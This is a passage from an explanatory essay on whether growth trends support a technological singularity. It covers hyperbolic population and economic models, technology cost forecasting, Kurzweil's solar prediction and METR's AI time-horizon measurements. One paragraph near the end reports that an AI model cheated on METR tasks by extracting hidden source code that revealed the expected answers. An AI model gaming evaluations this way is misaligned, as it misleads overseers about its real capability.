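where N is the number of people and t is the year. In the notation above, r is almost exactly 2. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, a remarkably good fit for such a simple formula over two thousand years. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. The group also claimed that the date was stable: Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

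| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

By early October 2026 the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, and the actual figure is still about 8.3 billion.

Accounts differ on when population left the curve. Kendiukhov puts the turning point at about 1970. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported in Science in 1987 that population was still ahead of the curve, in an article titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to about 2000. These accounts are compatible, because some concern the growth rate and others the total population. Growth peaked at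 a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula required it to rise from 1.7 per cent in 1970 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. But population was already ahead of the formula in 1970, and it stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. Someone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast sound for about 25 years after growth had stopped accelerating.

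Growth slowed because people had fewer children. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites United Nations figures that put worldwide fertility at 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. One explanation, which he builds into his own model, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources. Scarcity would have stopped the curve eventually, but it is a poor explanation of the slowdown, because fertility fell while living standards were rising. Von Foerster's group had expected their great-great-grandchildren to be squeezed to death rather than starve, but neither crowding nor starvation slowed the growth.

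### Why a larger population might grow faster

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave hyperbolic growth a stronger theoretical basis by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population has more inventors, whose discoveries everyone can use.

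In a simplified version of Kremer's model, population P is proportional to the level of technology, as Malthus would have it, and technology improves each year by a percentage proportional to P. Population then grows by the same percentage, so dP/dt = cP² for some constant c. This is the equation with r = 2, and its solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's simplest model gives only exponential growth because a given amount of computing yields a fixed amount of new knowledge, whereas in the simplified Kremer model a given number of people yields a fixed percentage improvement in existing knowledge.

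Kremer tested the theory on population estimates going back a million years. According to Roodman, he calculated the average growth rate between successive estimates and examined how it varied with population at the start of each interval. Using data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22 (standard error 0.11), which corresponds to r = 2.22. This confirms that larger populations grew faster over a very long period, but the data end just before fertility fell worldwide, so they can't show that larger populations still grow faster.

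### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Acceleration can also be described without a smooth hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) proposed that the economy grows exponentially for long periods and occasionally shifts to a much faster exponential. He fitted three exponential modes to 54 estimates of world output between two million BC and the end of the twentieth century, adapted from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. A further parameter for each transition controlled how abruptly one mode replaced another.

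In Hanson's model, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode. In the industrial mode, it doubles every 6.3 years once the transition is complete. The model's average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage was to be expected, because Hanson's model has more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola.

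Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also compared hunting with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared. The brain size of the largest-brained animals had doubled about every 34 million years, and the hunting mode grew some 150 times faster. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He expected such a transition within about a century, though his methods of dating it gave results from 1976 to 2120.

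Three ratios are a very small sample, and one of them compares an economy with the size of animal brains. The figure of about two weeks also depends on the choice of model. Another of Hanson's models, a plain sum of four exponentials, fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. In that model the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. World output grew 37-fold, while the plain sum predicted 35-fold growth and the model behind the two-week figure predicted 22-fold.

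Later growth gives a further reason for doubt. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. Hanson put the actual doubling time in 2000 at roughly 15 years, and explained the gap by saying the economy was only midway through a slow transition to the industrial mode. If so, the doubling time should have shortened, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

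No single growth mode in Hanson's model reaches infinite output in a finite time. That would require an endless series of modes, each so much faster than the last that they all fit into a finite time. Hanson considered such a series unreasonable and argued only that there might be one more mode.

### Roodman's model with chance built in

Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola and tried to account properly for chance. Kremer's method gives each interval between estimates a separate error, but real shocks have lasting effects. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, every later period starts from a lower level and grows more slowly. In Roodman's model, growth at each moment depends on the size of the economy, a constant rate of depreciation and a random shock, and the effects of each shock carry forward.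 The model produces a range of possible histories, with a probability for each.

David Roodman fitted his model of economic growth to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The growth rate rose with output to the power of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to r = 1.55. Starting from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10⁻⁶⁹. The researcher Tom Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

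That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and the chance that the model is wrong is vastly larger. Roodman himself points out that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He presents it as a check on conventional forecasts, in which growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

He also reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model included the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would fall in that range. The data are smoother than the model predicts, possibly because historians and economists filled gaps in the ancient record by interpolation.

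Roodman's theoretical argument is more persuasive than the date he projects. He says standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume it, by having population or technology grow at a rate set outside the model. When he let output feed back into everything that produces it (technology, capital, population and education), steady growth essentially never occurred. In one pair of simulations, two economies started with values that differed by about 0.3 per cent. One stayed poor permanently, and the other stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively.

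This also answers part of Chollet's objection that discoveries become harder to make. Roodman assumed that each advance makes the next one harder and still got an explosion, because a growing economy can afford more research and more of everything else. He calculated that a constant level of output would become stable in his example only if discoveries got harder much faster than they have in the United States since 1930.

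### Weak evidence from the distant past

All these fits rely on figures for periods when nobody was counting. Roodman uses an uncertainty range of plus or minus 75 per cent for world population in AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. The published series don't provide independent checks, since their compilers copied and adjusted one another's figures. Hanson rejected Kremer's estimates for the period before 10,000 BC as "forty year old speculations" and substituted newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people for the period between 1,000,000 and 500,000 BC. Roodman found that the half-million figure appears to result from an arithmetical error, because the area and density given in its source imply 9.65 million.

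Estimates of ancient output are weaker still, because they are derived largely from population. De Long assumed that the link between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries also held in earlier times. His method gives an income per person that rises from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, while later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison fall from $467 to $453. Roodman assumed an income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier. A curve's fit to ancient output therefore adds little evidence beyond its fit to ancient population.

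These errors probably don't change the broad finding that growth sped up. Populations that once took millennia to double later took decades, and no plausible correction would reverse that. But estimating the exponent and the date of the singularity requires much more precision, and the data may not be detailed enough to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few sudden shifts.

### Slower growth since the 1960s

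The modern figures are far better, and they count against the hyperbola. The world economy is now more than five times as large as it was in the 1960s, so on Roodman's exponent its growth rate should have more than doubled. Instead, the rate fell from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent recently.

Output that doubles in 19 years grows by about 3.7 per cent a year. The formula for t* implies that a hyperbola starting at that rate in 2019, with an exponent of 0.55 and no random shocks, would reach infinity about 50 years later, around 2069. Roodman's median is more than two decades earlier, which suggests that his fitted curve grows faster than the economy has recently. If the growth rate stays constant, the predicted infinity will remain about 50 years away.

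Roodman replies that nobody has a good explanation for steady growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. The economist Charles Jones proposed population growth as the most plausible ultimate source of this steadiness, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Roodman therefore thinks that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration. That is possible, but the steady growth is well measured even though it is unexplained, and two centuries of good data deserve more weight in a forecast for the next few decades than rough estimates for the Stone Age.

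The economist William Nordhaus tested for a coming singularity in work he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. Kendiukhov reports that Nordhaus took a singularity to mean a marked acceleration in economic growth and devised several empirical tests, which on the whole indicated that one was not near. Growth can accelerate markedly without approaching infinity, so this kind of singularity is much easier to find than von Foerster's doomsday, and failing to find it is more informative. However, the result predates the AI systems of the past few years, and such tests can only detect a change that has begun to affect the data.

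### What an infinity in a model means

None of these researchers expects an infinite number of people or infinite output. When a physical theory gives an infinite value, physicists usually conclude that the theory has stopped applying and that something it leaves out has become dominant. Ord suggests reading growth models the same way. A model must then fail by the date at which it predicts infinity, and may fail much earlier.

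Von Foerster's curve had to fail for biological reasons alone. It required population to grow by 10 per cent a year by 2017, far faster than births have ever increased any large population. The equation also treats growth as continuous, as if new people could have children immediately, when they take years to grow up. Bellina and colleagues show that their own models of population and innovation reach infinity only in continuous time. When the same models run in discrete steps, growth is still explosive but every value is finite. Ord applies similar reasoning to AI that improves AI, where each round of improvement also takes time.

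A model can be useful for decades before it fails. Von Foerster's 1960 formula implied a world population of about 5.6 billion for 1994, close to the actual figure of about 5.7 billion. The population had nearly doubled over more than three decades, and the formula came close partly because actual growth was faster than it implied at first and slower later. Its predictions for the years after 1994 were completely wrong.

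We also can't tell from an infinity in which direction the model will fail. In another version of his paper, Roodman (2020) adds natural resources that economic activity can use up, and the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the human system is unstable, not that it is bound to rise. Population growth instead slowed gradually as families became smaller, which is a reason to doubt that explosion and collapse are the only possibilities.

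The historical curves support the idea of a feedback loop. For thousands of years, larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. According to Open Philanthropy, this pattern changed in the last century or so, when women in most of the world had fewer children even as living standards rose. Better technology no longer produced a correspondingly larger supply of inventors. For growth to accelerate again as it did before, something else would have to turn extra output into extra inventive work. Roodman considers AI the most plausible candidate. Whether it can do this depends on what AI systems can do, which can't be inferred from population figures for the past ten thousand years.

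## How far a technology trend can be extended

World population and output are poor test cases for extrapolation because there is only one world and most of its historical data is guesswork. Individual technologies are better test cases because there are many of them, manufacturers kept accounts, and enough time has passed to check whether a trend fitted to the early years would have predicted the later ones. Researchers have checked this for dozens of technologies, and the trends predicted well, though over shorter periods than a forecast for 2045 requires.

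### Forecasting the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years each. They tested forecasts by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted a formula using only the data up to that year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every starting year and target year the records allowed. A close fit to past data is not enough for a formula to do well on this test.

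They compared six formulas that earlier researchers had proposed.

| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Total production to date; each doubling cuts cost by the same percentage | Best forecasts overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | The same, one year earlier | Much like Wright's law |
| Moore's law, generalized | Time alone; cost falls by the same percentage every year | Nearly as good, slightly worse at long range |
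| Goddard | Annual production, through economies of scale | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and annual production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Total production and time | Fitted the past well but forecast badly, so the researchers dropped it |

Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because production grew exponentially in nearly every case. When production grows and cost falls at steady rates, the two formulas describe the same curve. But Moore's law implies that cost falls as time passes, however much is produced, while Wright's law implies that cost falls only as people make more of the product, so progress slows when demand levels off. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with slowing production to tell which law is right, although that case matters most for extending a trend far into the future.

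They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between the predicted and the actual cost. The square root of this error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of more than a factor of five either way.

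Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors ought to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock whose effect never wears off. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If we measure errors in units of the technology's own yearly volatility, the expected squared error is

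(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the second bracket, τ comes from shocks that accumulate, and τ²/m comes from errors in estimating the trend. The τ²/m term is larger when the forecast horizon is longer than the period used to estimate the trend. With m = 5 yearly changes, which the researchers used for most of their tests, the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one year. With m = 33, it is less than six times as large.

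Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no significant improvement. For the remaining 53, they made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the next. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though data for such long horizons are limited.

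The evidence for twenty-year forecasts is thin, because only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one, and only two of those nine, transistors and memory chips, concern computing. All but six of the 53 technologies also improved slowly, getting cheaper by about 10 per cent a year or less, so their costs would halve at most three times in twenty years. Removing the 13 technologies that had not improved also relied on hindsight. Nuclear power was one of them, because its cost had risen, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out.

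Even so, the results support extrapolation more than many critics of Kurzweil would expect. Cost trends are real regularities that often last for decades, and forecasters can estimate the likely size of their errors in advance. But these forecasts do not show where a trend will end.

### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

On a logistic curve, a quantity A with a ceiling K grows at the rate

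k(1 − A/K)

where k is the growth rate it would have with no ceiling at all. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1 per cent. Suppose that A is now 10 and k is 10 per cent a year. If the ceiling is 1,000, A is growing by 9.9 per cent a year. If the ceiling is 1,000,000, it is growing by 9.9999 per cent. To tell these apart, someone would have to measure the growth rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and few records of technology are that good.

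| Years from now | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 69 | 74 |
| 40 | 355 | 546 |
| 60 | 803 | 4,018 |
| 80 | 968 | 28,947 |
| 100 | 996 | 180,507 |

After twenty years the quantity has grown sevenfold, and the two curves are still only 6 per cent apart. The difference becomes obvious only after the lower curve has slowed down, and by then the slowdown can be seen without a forecast.

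Past growth therefore can't show that the ceiling is far away, as enthusiasts claim, or that it is near, as others claim. Theodore Modis, who criticized Kurzweil on historical milestones, has spent much of his career fitting S-curves. Modis (1992), in *Prediction*, conceded that critics regard the uncertainty of the ceiling as the most serious argument against the method, but he did not want to give it up merely "for fear of making a mistake". He and Alain Debecker simulated S-curves with random errors to see how the uncertainty depends on the number of measurements, their quality, and how much of the curve they cover.

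Modis's forecast for the internet shows how large the mistake can be. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) saw growth slowing everywhere, with 68 per cent of people online in the United States, 45 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in the rest of the world. He declared the boom over and expected no significant growth outside the rich regions for a couple of decades. By 2017 about 90 per cent of Americans were online, according to survey figures cited by IP Carrier (2017). Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014) counted 2.5 billion users worldwide at the end of 2012. Even if every American and European was online by then, about 1.4 billion users lived elsewhere. That was nearly a quarter of the people outside those two regions, roughly triple the share Modis had reported less than eight years earlier.

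Growth has inevitably slowed since then. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) says that much of the internet is probably already at the saturation stage. Modis was therefore right that growth would follow an S-curve, but badly wrong about the level at which it would flatten. He might answer that cheap smartphones started a new S-curve after 2005, which may be true. But Kurzweil defends his exponential trend in the same way, and neither man's theory predicts when the next curve will start.

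In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis also uses the method against the singularity itself. He identifies the "knee" of Kurzweil's curve with the point where an S-curve starts to fall away from an exponential, and concludes that only about tenfold further growth remains. That follows only if the quantity is already at a tenth of its ceiling, and we can't infer that from the position of the knee.

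### Chips, aircraft and rockets

Moore's law has continued past many predictions of its end. When Gordon Moore published the trend in 1965, he projected it only ten years ahead. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that they could use light to print features much smaller than a micrometre, and Kurzweil's predicted end date of 2019 has also passed. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, an average of one doubling every two years for 53 years.

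That comparison somewhat overstates how well the law has held, because Blackwell joins two very large chips in a single package. Designers in 2026 still fit more transistors into each generation of processors, but they rely increasingly on joining and stacking chips. The price of a transistor, which matters more to the trend argument than the number of transistors, has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s than it did before.

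Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, had a very different history. It doubled about every two years in the 1990s and reached about 3 gigahertz by 2003. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected several thousand gigahertz by now, but faster chips ran too hot, and the fastest desktop processors today run at about 6 gigahertz. A forecaster in 2003 could not have told from the shape of the curves which of these two chip industry trends would continue for decades and which had already ended, though an engineer who understood heat might have.

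Growth in a technology can stop well short of any physical limit if people no longer want to pay for more of it, as happened with aircraft speed. The first official record, in 1906, was 41 kilometres per hour, and the 1976 record was about 3,530. If speed had kept growing at that average rate, aircraft would now fly at about 85,000 kilometres per hour, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. Engineers could have built something faster than the 1976 record-holder, a reconnaissance plane, but satellites took over much of its work, and airlines never found enough passengers to make supersonic flight profitable.

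A trend can also break by speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, finds that costs began to fall faster for each doubling of experience from about 2010. In its central scenario, the price of launching a kilogram falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, provided that the mass sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3 per cent a year. The condition comes from Wright's law, which ties falling costs to accumulated experience, so the fall in price stalls if demand for launches does.

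### Solar power and the eight doublings

Kurzweil's forecast for solar power is the clearest test of his method, because he gave a starting point, a doubling time and a date. According to Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said in 2011 that the total amount of solar energy had doubled every two years for 20 years and needed eight more doublings to meet all of the world's energy needs, which would take 16 years, until 2027. Innovation Toronto quotes a fuller version of his remarks, in which he put the starting share at half a per cent and added two doublings for growth in demand, moving the date to 2031.

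On the 16-year schedule, solar should have reached 64 per cent of the world's energy by 2025. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) puts solar generation in 2025 at 2,778 terawatt-hours, or about 10 exajoules. Total energy supply was just over 600 exajoules, according to figures in Evans and Nam's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). Solar therefore supplied about 1.7 per cent.

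This comparison is somewhat unfair to solar power. Evans and Nam point out that about two-thirds of primary energy goes to waste, mostly as heat from burning fuel, whereas people can use nearly all the electricity from a solar panel. If the world needs only about 200 exajoules of useful energy, solar's share is 5 per cent. Kurzweil's forecast is still off by a factor of more than ten, and it remains wrong even with his extra four years.

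Kurzweil overestimated solar's starting share of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond, using BP's figures, put solar at about 0.22 per cent of energy use in 2014, less than half of what he had claimed for 2011. *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance* (Solar Power World, 2016) quotes him as saying that solar had by then reached 2 per cent of the world's energy, "right on schedule". The year before, it had produced about 1 per cent of the world's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. He also assumed too short a doubling time, two years. By Ember's figures, solar output grew elevenfold between 2015 and 2025, a doubling about every three years. Doubling every two years would have meant 32-fold growth. An economist at Econlib (2008) had written of an earlier version of the forecast that the world would be very lucky to average a doubling every two years for two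 decades.

Kurzweil's forecast also moved from the falling price of solar panels to the amount of energy they would supply. Panel prices had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, halving roughly every seven years. Solar energy use had grown by 42.5 per cent a year between 1983 and 2013, doubling every two years. Cheaper panels helped, but growth that fast also required subsidies, new factories and a very small starting point. Solar's share of the world's energy cannot exceed 100 per cent, whereas a price can keep halving for a long time. Later doublings in solar use also require much more land, grid connections and storage than the early ones did.

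Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and they gave error bars only for cost. In an appendix, they nevertheless extended the growth of solar use as an illustration. This had solar supplying 20 per cent of the world's energy in 2027, which also won't happen.

### When a simple trend beats the experts

Kurzweil was far too hopeful, but the experts did no better on solar power. Farmer and Lafond compared their extrapolation with an International Energy Agency (IEA) scenario that was supposed to be favourable to renewable energy, in which solar panels generated 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the IEA's own estimate that solar had passed 8 per cent by 2025, and output grew by about 30 per cent that year. One more three-year doubling would bring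 it close to 16 per cent more than two decades early. Anyone who took the IEA's scenario as a guide would have been far too cautious.

A plain trend would have served better than informed opinion in other cases too. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that MIT's *Technology Review* picked out, found the magazine's forecasts poor, and suggested watching for technologies with rapid, sustained improvement instead. Experts know why the current year is special, and they may have a stake in the forecast, but a trend line includes the effect of many earlier years that also seemed special at the time.

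All exponentials end, but that is equally true in every year of a trend that lasts half a century, so a sceptic can't dismiss an extrapolation just by pointing it out. To disagree usefully, the sceptic has to say roughly when growth will slow, or at what level, and why. The engineer who predicted that clock speeds would stall because of heat met that standard, unlike people who merely felt that Moore's law had gone on long enough.

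Modis has proposed a rival forecast to the singularity. In the update to his study of milestones, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he says that an exponential trend predicted three milestones of cosmic importance, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none occurred. His logistic curve puts the next one around 2033. Anyone who counts the rise of deep learning in the 2010s as a milestone would judge the two curves differently. His forecast still allows for major technological advances, since he suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

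### From a quantity to an event

Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of a transistor fell by about 40 per cent a year over the period they studied. If that trend continues for twenty years, the improvement will be 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 doublings. Their formula gives a typical error of a factor of six in either direction, which is less than four years of progress at that rate. So if the trend holds for a fast-moving technology, one can predict with some confidence when it will reach a given price. Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on about twice as many doublings in less time.

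We cannot tell from a price forecast what people will do with the product. Hindcasting tests thousands of cost predictions made from past costs, but none about what would happen once a cost fell below some level. Exponential improvement is also common. Beer in Japan got cheaper by about 3 per cent a year, and the studies that *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) draws on found steady improvement at rates from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, depending on the technology. If steady exponential improvement were enough to cause a break in history, many such breaks would already have happened.

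People can sometimes infer an event from a trend, but they need to know what connects the two. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting any cheaper. They calculated that solar had an even chance of undercutting it by about 2024. Many buyers would probably then switch, since buyers commonly respond to prices. The price of reading a human genome fell even faster than the price of transistors over the period in their data. But nobody could have used that trend to predict which diseases doctors would learn to cure, because the connection between reading genes and curing diseases was mostly unknown.

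Cheap computing is more like the genome in this respect. An enormous number of calculations per dollar might let people build machines that design better machines, but charts of past prices contain no example of this. More direct measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, go back only a few years.

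## What the growth curves of AI capability do and do not show

The best-known of these direct measures is a chart by the research nonprofit METR that tracks the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete. That length has doubled every few months, and supporters of the trend argument often cite the chart. Each point is a statistical estimate, so the chart's value as evidence depends on how METR makes the estimates.

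### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, and METR leaves their speed out of the calculation.

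The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times them. Engineers typically make a total of about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29 per cent of tasks without valid timings, it uses an expert's figure instead. It then runs each AI system on each task several times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure.

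From these results METR fits a curve for each system:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the system's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is

t = 2^(α/β)

This is a logistic curve, but it shows how one system's results vary with task length, not how growth levels off over time. It also averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

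The horizons below come from METR's page and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). OpenAI made the first three systems and Anthropic made the other two.

| AI system | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
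| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the calculation starts. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows about 7.5 doublings in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or one every 142 days, which is similar to METR's figure since 2023.

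METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 110 days.

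### From sixteen hours to a working month

Extending this trend from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours requires log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings.

| Task length | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 1.3 | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
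| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 30 months | 45 months |

Starting from spring 2026, the rates in the table would bring the horizon to a working month between early 2027 and early 2028. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if its horizon is about a week, the faster rates have been more accurate so far. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's data to the same task lengths and warns that the resulting dates assume the trend continues and do not predict when AI will replace software products.

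These dates are useful to anyone planning a software business, but none of them marks a singularity. The fitted curve is exponential, so it never reaches infinity, and its values stop being meaningful within a few years. At the fastest rate, the horizon would exceed a working life, about 80,000 hours, in three years, and METR could not time a person on a task that long.

A forecaster also needs some idea of when the growth will slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system learns from whether its attempts succeed. Once this takes up a sizeable share of all the computing they can afford, it can't keep growing faster than the rest, so the post predicted a slowdown in 2026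 or 2027. The slowdown had not shown up by November 2026, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still meant tenfold growth a year.

### How uncertain the hours are

The estimates for the best systems are very imprecise because METR had few tasks that were too long for them to complete. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings from 16 hours to a working month. Timothy B. Lee quotes David Rein of METR as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had in May 2026.

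The human timings are another weak point. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing of substance. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), suggests that this goes too far. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

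The trend is more robust than the horizons because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a forecast date by three and a half to eight months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that would also change the slope. If METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, the timings for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short ones.

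Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. A small gain in ability can therefore move a system's time horizon across that whole range, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon crossed most of this range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may come from the choice of tasks.

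Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. In one task, according to METR's summary of the evaluation (2026), the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is over four and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest of METR's rates.

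Finally, a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is the main problem with these systems and that a 50 per cent chart does not address it. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter. When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (later revised upward) and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. Extending the same fitted curve to 99 per cent would give about 30 seconds. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model, in which a system has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. On that model, the 99 per cent horizon would be about two minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring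 them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other.

### A straight line or an exponential curve

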